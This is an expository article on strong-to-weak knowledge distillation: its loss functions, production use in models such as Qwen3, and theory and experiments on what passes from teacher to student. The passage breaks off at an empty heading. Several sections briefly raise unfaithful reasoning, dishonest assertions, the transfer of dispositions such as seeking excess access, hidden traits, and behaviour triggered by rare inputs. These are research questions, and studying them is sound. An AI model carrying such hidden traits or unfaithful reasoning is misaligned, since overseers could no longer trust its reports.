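# Strong-to-weak supervision: what distillation can and cannot pass from a teacher model to a student

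## Distillation and the strong-to-weak setting

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the aim is usually to get much of its performance from a model that costs less to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They tested it on handwritten digits and speech. Developers of language models now use distillation routinely. It is the main form of strong-to-weak supervision, in which the supervisor is more capable than the model it supervises.

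A student learns only from what the training method exposes, usually the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. This does not directly copy the teacher's knowledge, capacity or internal structure, and researchers disagree about which of the teacher's properties the student acquires anyway. Comparing the two models' test scores is easy, but it is harder to find out whether the student is as honest as the teacher, or as reliable when it states how sure it is.

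A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prefix), it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats. In ordinary training, the model processes existing text. At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (the target). The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Distillation uses the same process, except that the teacher supplies the targets.

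### Four channels from teacher to student

Take the prefix "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1.

In sampled-text distillation the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them like any other text. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher-written response $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

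where $q$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this approach for machine translation. It now dominates the distillation of written reasoning, for reasons that Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out: makers of closed models often withhold the probabilities, and models from different families cut text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not line up.

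A sampled word reveals little about the distribution it came from. Suppose the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Melbourne 0.1 and a third word 0.2. When the teacher samples Canberra, the student's target is 1 for Canberra and 0 for every other word, which is the same target it would get if the teacher had given Canberra 0.99. One time in ten, the teacher samples Melbourne, and the target is 1 for Melbourne instead. Over many samples from the same prefix, the word frequencies would approach the teacher's probabilities, and the average loss would approach the loss from training on those probabilities directly. But it takes about 320 samples to estimate the 0.7 to within five percentage points, and almost every prefix in a long response occurs only once.

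Logit distillation gives the student the whole distribution. The student lowers the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities $p$ to its own,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

averaged over positions. The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions agree. A single pass over the Australian prefix now reveals the 0.7, and also that Sydney is twice as likely as Melbourne, which is the kind of information that makes such soft labels a carrier of knowledge.

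The teacher's full probabilities add more information to a sampled token when the next token is more uncertain. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-2 medium, a small older language model. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities reached a given loss in fewer steps than one trained on the actual next tokens, and the advantage was largest on text whose next token was hardest to predict. The baseline used real web text rather than text sampled from the teacher, but in both cases each target is a single token. When the teacher is nearly certain, a sample already conveys most of the information in its probabilities. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that teacher probabilities are often this concentrated, which makes it attractive to store only the few most likely tokens.

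Hinton and colleagues added a control, the temperature $\tau$, to the formula that turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary distribution. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, and dividing by their sum, 1.600, gives softened probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order is the same, but Canberra is now 2.6 times as likely as Melbourne, down from seven times, and unlikely words weigh more in the loss. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to 1 afterwards, so a student that matches the softened distribution exactly also matches the original.

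Small students often cannot match the teacher's output exactly. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments, students with 300 or more units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower temperatures. They interpreted this to mean that a student too small to learn everything from the teacher benefits from ignoring the teacher's least likely answers.

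When an exact match is out of reach, the choice of loss decides which errors the student makes. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. Compare two imperfect students on the Australian prefix:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
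| Student B | 0.78 | 0.219 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Student A has the lower forward KL, because student B gives almost no probability to a word that the teacher uses one time in ten. Student B has the lower reverse KL, because student A puts a quarter of its probability on a word that the teacher rarely uses. So a student trained with reverse KL can become more certain than its teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) saw a related pattern in generated text. Moving from forward to reverse KL made the student's outputs less varied and often better, and the best choice depended on the task.

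Sampled-text and logit distillation share a weakness when the training text is fixed. The student trains on prefixes that somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own. An early mistake then leads to prefixes it never trained on. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this concern to robotics-style imitation learning, where a learner with a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can, in the worst case, fall behind the expert by order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

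On-policy distillation lets the student write the text and has the teacher score each token of it:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $D$ can be forward KL, reverse KL or something between them. With a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each method lifted the student above its starting point. The on-policy gain was 2.1 times that of the standard methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic reasoning.

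A version that needs less compute scores only the token that the student wrote, by the logarithm of $p/q$. If student A writes Melbourne, the score is $\log(0.10/0.25)$, about −0.92, and training makes Melbourne less likely. The score does not indicate that Canberra is a better replacement than Sydney. Song and Zheng explain that the usual update raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to the probability that the student already gives them, so it barely raises the logit of a token that is likely under the teacher but that the student almost never produces.

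In feature distillation, the student also learns to match the teacher's internal activations or attention patterns. The simplest form reduces a squared distance $\lVert W h_S - h_T \rVert^2$ between a student activation $h_S$ and a teacher activation $h_T$, with a learned matrix $W$ to bridge their different sizes. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, cites two well-known examples: FitNets, which uses hints from the teacher's middle layers, and MiniLM, which transfers attention distributions. Such methods exist because a student that matches the teacher's outputs may not reproduce its intermediate computation. They require the teacher's weights, so anyone who can reach the teacher only through a paid interface cannot use them.

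### Supervision from above and from below

Strong-to-weak supervision has a better-known opposite. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Then they measured what share of the gap the student had closed:

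$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{strong model's score with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}.$$

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

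Burns and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the strong student already has good representations of the task, so the supervisor only has to elicit them, not teach the student anything new. But the supervisor's quality still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds in which the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit how well the strong model can perform.

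This explanation no longer applies when the teacher is the stronger model. Its answers are better than the student's own, but they may rest on facts or computations that the student lacks. For example, a teacher answers "Canberra" because it learned the capital of Australia in training. A student that lacks this fact can still memorize the answer, and its response to that one prompt will look the same. When an answer depends on a hundred such facts, the student may copy its length, tone and confidence without gaining the ability to get the next one right. The typical risk is therefore that the student copies correct statements it has no grounds for, rather than mistakes it could have avoided, as in weak-to-strong training.

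"Strong" and "weak" describe the teacher and student at the start of training, but the student can overtake the teacher on a narrow task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) includes a test on logic puzzles with a teacher of 8 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. Ordinary on-policy distillation left the student below the teacher's score of 64.5, while the paper's proposed method raised the student above it.

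### Distillation in current models

"Strong-to-weak distillation" became the name of a production stage with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using it for the six smaller models, which have from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The student first trains on text from the larger models, some of it with written reasoning and some without. It then writes its own responses and learns to match the logits of one of two teachers, the larger of which has 235 billion parameters.

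The report also compares distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already been trained on text generated by the teacher and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6 after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 after 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the time needed to train the teacher.

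The Qwen Team also claim that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve. They cite the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent under distillation and did not change under reinforcement learning. On a test of 30 problems, that is a difference of one problem. The 2025 edition of the competition also shows a gain of one problem, so the evidence for the speed advantage is much stronger than the evidence for new abilities.

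Other developers use similar methods. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using the two-phase procedure for small models that process images as well as text. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini Team reports distilling every model of "Flash" size and below, storing a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities at each position to save space. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral cuts layers and width out of a larger model, then trains the remainder by logit distillation. A student made that way starts with some of the larger model's weights, so a property could reach it through those weights as well as through outputs.

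In 2026 developers also used distillation to merge several specialist models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, each trained for a domain such as mathematics or coding. *Motif 3* (2026) reports the same design with seven teachers. These teachers are stronger than the student only in their own domains, so the results are less direct evidence of what a small model can learn from a large one.

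Developers differ on how much of the teacher's distribution to pass on. DeepSeek uses the full vocabulary, arguing that scoring single tokens gives noisy updates and unstable training. Motif's developers scored only the student's sampled token, although they had the full distribution available. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) directly compares two methods in a truly strong-to-weak case, a document-reading system with teachers of 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.8 billion. Matching several candidate tokens at each position worked better overall than scoring only the sampled one. The report's tentative explanation is that a low-capacity student benefits from information about how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

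### Four properties and what it would take for them to pass

All of these reports judge success by benchmark scores. Wang objects that a student can match its teacher's score and still differ in how it handles uncertainty, reasons or refuses requests, because training constrains only the signals it compares between the two models. Evaluations should measure each property separately, on inputs where it matters, and should also compare the student with itself before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added this baseline to published experiments on mathematics, they found that distillation had lowered the student's score in most configurations.

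Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. When a calibrated model is 80 per cent confident in its answers, about 80 per cent of them are correct. For calibration to pass from teacher to student, the student's confidence has to match its own accuracy. Copying the teacher's confidence is not enough and may do harm. If a student is 90 per cent confident wherever the teacher is, but is right only 60 per cent of the time on those answers, its confidence is misleading.

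A model is honest if it asserts only what it represents as true. Burns and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which concerns whether the assertion is true. If a student repeats an honest teacher's sentence without representing whether it is true, the student's assertion can be dishonest, or at least empty. Distillation has passed on honesty if the student's assertions follow its own internal representations, including on questions where these differ from the teacher's.

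Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning includes what determined its answer. If a hint in the prompt determined the answer, for example, faithful reasoning mentions the hint. A student can learn to write steps that look like the teacher's while reaching its answer in some other way, so a test of faithfulness has to change what determines the student's answer and check whether the written reasoning changes with it.

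Each of these three properties relates a model's outputs to that same model's accuracy, representations or computation. A student can learn what to output by training on a teacher's outputs, but the other side of each relation has to come from the student itself, and a weaker student is less able to supply it.

Goal-directed behaviour is different because it consists of choices. Here, the teacher may pass on a disposition, which is a stable tendency to choose one kind of action over another across situations, such as seeking more access than a task requires. The disposition has passed if the student makes the teacher's kind of choice in situations that were not in the training data, since repeating choices from the data would show only memorization.

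Researchers hold three views on what a student learns from a teacher's outputs. The first is that a student that matches its teacher closely on a wide enough range of inputs also acquires the properties behind the outputs. The second is that a weaker student copies the teacher's style but not its substance, because training on the text does not transfer the knowledge and capacity that made the teacher's answers good. The third is that a student can acquire traits that no reader would find in the training data, as happens in subliminal learning, where the data have nothing to do with the trait.

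## The view that outputs are enough

Suppose a student gives every possible next token the same probability as its teacher does after every possible prefix. The two models would then write any given response equally often, and nobody who saw only their inputs and outputs could tell them apart. The student would refuse the same requests and make the same mistakes with the same stated confidence. It would share all of the teacher's behavioural properties, meaning those that depend only on which outputs a model gives to which inputs, including properties that nobody measured or trained for.

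This is true by definition, so critics have to dispute whether a full match ever happens. A match may fail because the training inputs leave out situations that matter (coverage), because training ends at weights that do not reproduce the teacher although better weights exist (optimisation), or because no setting of the student's weights can reproduce the teacher (capacity). Supporters of the view attribute every missing property to one of these causes, and expect broader data, better training or a larger student to fix it.

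Real students match only approximately, and small errors add up over a long response. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses that the teacher writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Suppose only two words are possible at each position, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.72 where the teacher gives 0.70. The KL divergence is about 0.001 per token, which adds up to about 1 across 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for any event to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which here is 0.71. So even if a student is very close to its teacher at every token, there may be no useful guarantee about how often it will write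 a given kind of response.

### What soft labels add

This view takes its account of knowledge from Hinton and colleagues, who proposed treating a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. They thought researchers tended to identify knowledge with a model's weights, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different structure could have the same knowledge. The learned mapping includes the probabilities of wrong answers. A classifier that sees a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot", and such ratios show how the classifier generalises.

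Their digit experiments tested how much of this a student could learn. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74. The teacher had trained on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the student did well without seeing any of them.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that 3 was a very unlikely answer. The researchers used test performance to choose how much to raise a single number, the student's bias toward answering 3. With that change, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits,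 but it had not learned how common threes are.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, explain the benefit of soft labels as a reduction in noise. Suppose a blurred digit is a 3 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, and the student currently gives 3 a probability of 0.9. With an ordinary label, the student's loss on this image is 0.11 if the label is 3 and 2.30 if it is 8. With the true probabilities as the label, the loss is always 0.76, the weighted average of the two. This removes the variation caused by randomly drawing a label, without changing the expected loss. Menon and colleagues prove that the variance of the training loss is never higher with the true probabilities than with ordinary labels, and that it is equal only in special cases, such as when each input has one certain label.

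A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities $p^*$. For a student $f$ trained on $N$ examples with the teacher's probabilities $p$, Menon and colleagues bound how far the training loss $\tilde R$ can be from the loss $R$ on the whole population:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{V}\big[p(x)^{\top}\ell(f(x))\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - p^*(x)\rVert_2\Big)^2 .$$

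Here $\ell(f(x))$ lists the student's loss for each possible label. The first term shrinks as the data grow, and the second depends only on how good the teacher's probabilities are. The result assumes a bounded loss and separate training data for teacher and student. It is only an upper bound, so a teacher with poor probabilities could still produce a good student.

The bound suggests that a more accurate teacher is not always a better one. Menon and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, when they distilled teachers with 8 to 56 layers into 8-layer students. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. A capability gap between the deepest teachers and the student could produce the same pattern. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian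 Teachers* (2026) supports the explanation that noise in the teacher's probabilities is responsible. It found that teachers whose probabilities were closer to the true ones gave students higher accuracy and steadier training.

Sampling more text has a similar effect when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, the noise reaching the student falls in proportion to $1/k$ when the teacher answers each input $k$ times.

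In all of this theory, soft labels help because they are close to the truth, and the student need not resemble its teacher in any other way. In one of the models in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, the teacher uses every input feature and the student uses only some of them. The paper proves that the student ends at the same weights whether it trains on the teacher's predictions or on ordinary labels, and that using the teacher's predictions only reduces noise in training. But the proof assumes an ideal teacher and a supply of correct labels. Developers of language models often use a teacher because they have no correct answers to train on, and in that case the teacher can do more than reduce noise.

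### When a student can recover its teacher exactly

In simple settings, a student that sees enough outputs ends up with the teacher's weights. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a linear teacher, which multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. This probability is the soft label, and reversing the conversion recovers the exact total, whereas a yes-or-no label reveals only whether the total was positive. Each soft-labeled example therefore gives one linear equation for the $d$ unknown weights, and $d$ linearly independent examples determine all of them.

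Phuong and Lampert prove that training finds this solution. If $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the $n$ training inputs and $w_*$ is the teacher's weight vector, the student's weights approach

$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_*, & n \ge d,\\ X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}w_*, & n < d. \end{cases}$$

The second line is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions that appear in the training data. The student learns nothing about the other directions, however long it trains. This is an exact statement of the coverage problem. The proof assumes that the student is also linear and starts from zero, that the inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution, and that training proceeds in very small steps until it converges. Phuong and Lampert extend it to networks of several linear layers, which can compute the same functions but train differently. Language models are far from linear, and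 different weights can give them the same outputs.

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks more generally when distilling a trained model takes fewer resources than learning the same task from scratch. In his definition, the distiller receives the source model $f$, including its weights, and sample inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It must find a model $g$ of another type with a low error, $\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g(x) \ne f(x)]$.

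If the target type can imitate every source model as closely as desired, the distiller needs very few inputs. To reach an error below $\epsilon$ with a failure probability of $\delta$, it needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ inputs, however complex the models are. For an error of 1 per cent and a failure probability of 5 per cent, that is about 300 times a constant. The theorem does not provide a fast way to find $g$, and it does not apply when the target type is too limited to imitate the source. In that case, Boix-Adserà asks only for the best available imitation, and cites earlier work showing that for some types of model no finite number of inputs guarantees even that.

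Two of his examples distinguish the value of outputs from the value of internal access. In both, the aim is to extract an explicit form of what a network has learned. In the first, the network has learned a function that depends on only $k$ of its $d$ yes-or-no input features. In the second, it has learned a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests.

| What the distiller can use | Function of $k$ features out of $d$ | Decision tree with $s$ nodes |
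|---|---|---|
| Labelled random examples | At least about $d^k$ steps on noisy data (conjectured) | About $d^{\log s}$ steps with the best known method |
| Answers to inputs it chooses | Polynomial in $d$ and $2^k$ | NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method |
| The network's activations as well | Not needed | Polynomial in $d$ and $s$ for uniformly random inputs, under an assumption about the activations |

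With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 5$ matter, $d^k$ is $10^{15}$. Outputs are enough here if the distiller can choose the inputs, because it can change some features at a time and check whether the answer changes. The number of queries it needs then grows only with $k \log d$ and $2^k$.

For decision trees, outputs alone are not enough to make the search fast. Boix-Adserà's method assumes that each partial path through the tree can be read from the network's activations as a simple weighted sum. The algorithm can then test whether the network represents each candidate path and discard those that fail. Access to internals makes an accurate copy much faster to find in this case, but the copy still has to reproduce the same behaviour.

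### Students that improve without matching

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether students match their teachers in practice. They distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity to the teacher, which they measured partly by how often the two models' top answers agree. Many of their experiments used self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. In that case the student could match its teacher perfectly, since it could have the same weights.

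On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images once it had enough data. On CIFAR-100, with ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, agreement stayed below 80 per cent even with the largest training set. With less data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as its agreement with the teacher rose. The improvement came from the student's failure to match its teacher, since a perfect match would have had the same accuracy.

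Even the agreement that Stanton and colleagues did observe was weak evidence that the student had copied its teacher. Two accurate models agree on many images because both are right. As a control, the researchers distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher, and it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did.

Stanton and colleagues also looked for the cause of the mismatch. Larger students did little better, which made capacity an unlikely explanation. More varied training images raised agreement only slightly. But students also failed to match the teacher on the images they had trained on, which suggested that optimisation was the problem. A 20-layer student agreed with the teacher on 79 per cent of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 per cent after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights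 and the teacher's final weights. Students still ended far from a match when the teacher's share of the mixture was a quarter or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when it was 37.5 per cent.

This last experiment is the best evidence that poor fidelity is a practical problem, because a perfect solution existed and a student whose weights started close enough to the teacher's found it. A smaller student can't hold all the teacher's weights, so its developer can't use the same method. The nearest equivalent is to start from a pruned copy of the larger model, as Mistral did for Ministral 3.

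Fidelity was also useful when the teacher was much better than the student. When several networks together served as the teacher, closer agreement tended to bring higher accuracy, and the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in self-distillation on small datasets, too, students that agreed more with the teacher gained more from distillation. The link was strong, although no student matched the teacher perfectly. Imperfect fidelity is therefore common, but the gains from distillation can still be related to how closely the student matches the teacher.

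### How much comes from the teacher

Distillation could also improve a student in ways that have little to do with its particular teacher. For example, soft labels discourage extreme confidence, which alone can help a model generalise. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) tried to separate this effect from transfer from the teacher in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, training more than 4,000 models in 22 setups that covered images, audio and text.

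In their main experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues used self-distillation, with teacher and student starting from the same initial weights. The student's loss gave a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to the teacher's probabilities and the rest to the correct labels. They compared this student with two controls. One trained on the labels alone, with the data in a different order from the teacher's. The other trained with a uniform distribution in place of the teacher's probabilities, which gives every answer the same probability and so contains no information. They counted transfer only if the student was significantly closer to the teacher than both controls were on most of their measures of similarity.

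The table shows results for one teacher in each setting. Disagreement is the share of test items on which the model's top answer differs from the teacher's. The distilled figure is for $\alpha = 0.9$, and the accuracies are the best for any $\alpha$.

| Setting | Disagreement, labels only | Disagreement, distilled | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet images | 15.3% | 15.1% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
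| TinyImageNet, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Shakespeare text, predicted by character | 24.6% | 18.2% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet images, smaller student | 26.4% | 23.5% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

In the first three settings, a target with no information produced a more accurate model than the teacher did. In the last two, the teacher's probabilities gave the best result. These two include the only text setting in the table and the only one with a smaller student, so they are closer to strong-to-weak distillation of language models. The text models were tiny, though, and had a vocabulary of 65 characters.

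The teacher in the first row got 99.98 per cent of its training images right with almost no loss, so its probabilities on those images were nearly the same as the labels. Distilling on them could reveal hardly anything about the teacher, which explains the result. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on randomly altered images, its training accuracy fell to 84 per cent, and much more passed to the student. Supporters of the outputs view can fairly attribute the first result to a poor choice of inputs.

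Distillation increased the student's agreement with the teacher more where the teacher was wrong than where it was right. In the Shakespeare experiment, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's errors but by only about 2 points on its correct answers. In the second TinyImageNet experiment, agreement on errors rose by about 12 points. The pattern was stronger in larger students. As student width increased from 10 to 100 per cent of the teacher's, the gain on correct answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain on errors more than five times.

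Mason-Williams and colleagues explain this through the loss. For a wrong answer $k$, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha p_k,$$

so training makes the answer more likely whenever $\alpha p_k$, the weighted teacher probability, is larger than the student's probability $q_k$. The labels alone would always make it less likely.

Part of the imbalance probably arises because distillation had more room to increase agreement with the teacher on its errors than on its correct answers. The control model, trained on labels, is often right where the teacher is right and so already agrees with it there, but the labels push it away from the teacher's wrong answers. The result therefore does not show that errors generally pass more easily than knowledge. It is also consistent with the view that outputs are enough, since an exact copy of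 the teacher would reproduce every error.

Another experiment shows that a teacher can pass a specific error to its student. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". On clean test prompts, this teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students with $\alpha = 0.9$ wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times on average. Controls trained on labels wrote "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times.

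### Equal scores and unequal properties

Wang argues that benchmark scores are not enough evidence to judge a student by. He describes distillation as a lossy projection. One could observe many things about a model on a given input, including its answer, its confidence, the evidence it cites, and whether it refuses. Training and evaluation keep a few of these and drop the rest, so two models can agree on what is kept and differ on the others.

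For a teacher $T$, a student $S$ and a main score $m$, Wang writes the worrying case as

$$m(S) \approx m(T) \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta_c(T, S; \mathcal{D}_c) \gg 0,$$

where the loss on some other capability $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(T, S; \mathcal{D}_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T, x), \phi_c(S, x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\phi_c$ is an observable sign of the capability, $d_c$ measures how much the two models differ on it, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which the capability matters.

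Suppose the teacher and student both answer the same 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the teacher expresses doubt 18 times and the student never does. If $\phi_c$ is 1 when a model expresses doubt and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the 20 missed questions, then $\Delta_c$ is 0.9. A user who relies on expressed doubt to catch mistakes would catch 18 of the teacher's and none of the student's. Accuracy measures only how often a model answers correctly, so many different patterns of behaviour, including these two, produce the same number.

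This also happens with real models. Wang cites a test of distilled code models in which researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs do. They found differences in behaviour of up to 62 per cent that measuring accuracy had not revealed.

Wang's argument shows that equal scores do not imply equal properties, but it does not refute the claim that a full match of outputs would be enough. A student that matches the teacher's probability for every token after every prefix also matches all of its behaviour, including its calibration, refusals and citations. A supporter of this view can conclude that developers should match more of the teacher's distribution, on more inputs.

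The strength of this reply depends on the cause of the failure. Optimisation may improve, and Stanton and colleagues showed that better solutions can exist. Coverage of possible inputs can also improve, but it can never be complete. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prefixes of ten tokens, so the student has to generalise from its training data for almost all inputs. It may generalise differently from the teacher, and the data may contain no examples of a behaviour that the teacher shows only after a rare trigger.

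Limited capacity is the hardest of the three to dismiss as a failure of practice, because strong-to-weak distillation usually aims for a smaller model. If a student cannot represent everything the teacher does, better training can only change which parts it gets right. Researchers cannot use the argument from a full match to predict which properties survive a partial match, so they have to measure whether each one does.

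### What matching internals adds

Feature distillation gives the student more to match than the teacher's outputs. In FitNets, an early example, the student matches the teacher's activations at a middle layer. In MiniLM, a later method for language models, it matches the teacher's attention (how strongly each token draws on the others) and the relations among the vectors that attention combines.

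*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether matching outputs is enough to pass on an image classifier's less visible properties. It compared distillation from output probabilities with the FitNets method and with a contrastive method, which uses activations from just before the output. Each comparison also included a student trained without a teacher.

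In one experiment, the teacher had learned to ignore changes in brightness and colour. It gave the same answer to an original and a recoloured image 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for an independent student. A student that matched only the teacher's output probabilities reached 82.1 per cent, closing about half of the gap without seeing a recoloured image in training. The contrastive method reached 79.5 per cent. Students of a teacher without colour training scored much lower, so most of the benefit came from what this teacher had learned about colour and not from distillation in general.

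The FitNets method passed on little of the teacher's handling of colour when it used a middle layer. It worked better as Ojha and colleagues moved the matched layer closer to the output, and students in that series did best when they matched the output scores. Ojha and colleagues suggest that a student can match a middle layer but use it differently in later layers; matching the output constrains every layer before it.

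Weaknesses also passed through outputs, though less clearly. Ojha and colleagues slightly altered images to fool the teacher, then tested the successful ones on students. These images fooled an independent student 44.2 per cent of the time and distilled students 48 to 52 per cent of the time. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled students no more often than independent ones. So the distilled students had picked up some weaknesses particular to this teacher, although the effect was small.

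Students also became more like their teachers on kinds of images that neither had trained on. On outline drawings, one student's agreement with its teacher rose from 12 per cent to at least 30 per cent under some methods. Ojha and colleagues propose that a teacher's outputs show how close each image is to the boundary between two answers. A student that matches enough of these distances learns where the boundary lies, and so how the teacher would classify new images.

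Differences in architecture limited what passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a transformer (the design behind most language models) and the student was a convolutional network (an older design for images), colour invariance passed more weakly and the teacher's particular weaknesses did not pass at all. Training the student to match the teacher's activations did not solve this problem.

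Mason-Williams and colleagues also tried feature distillation on their Shakespeare models. Matching the fourth of six blocks of layers reduced disagreement with the teacher from 25.2 to 24.1 per cent, while matching the fifth, which is closer to the output, reduced it to 20.4 per cent. As with distillation from outputs, agreement rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers, so matching internal features did not filter out the errors a developer would prefer not to pass on.

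### Same behaviour and same mechanism

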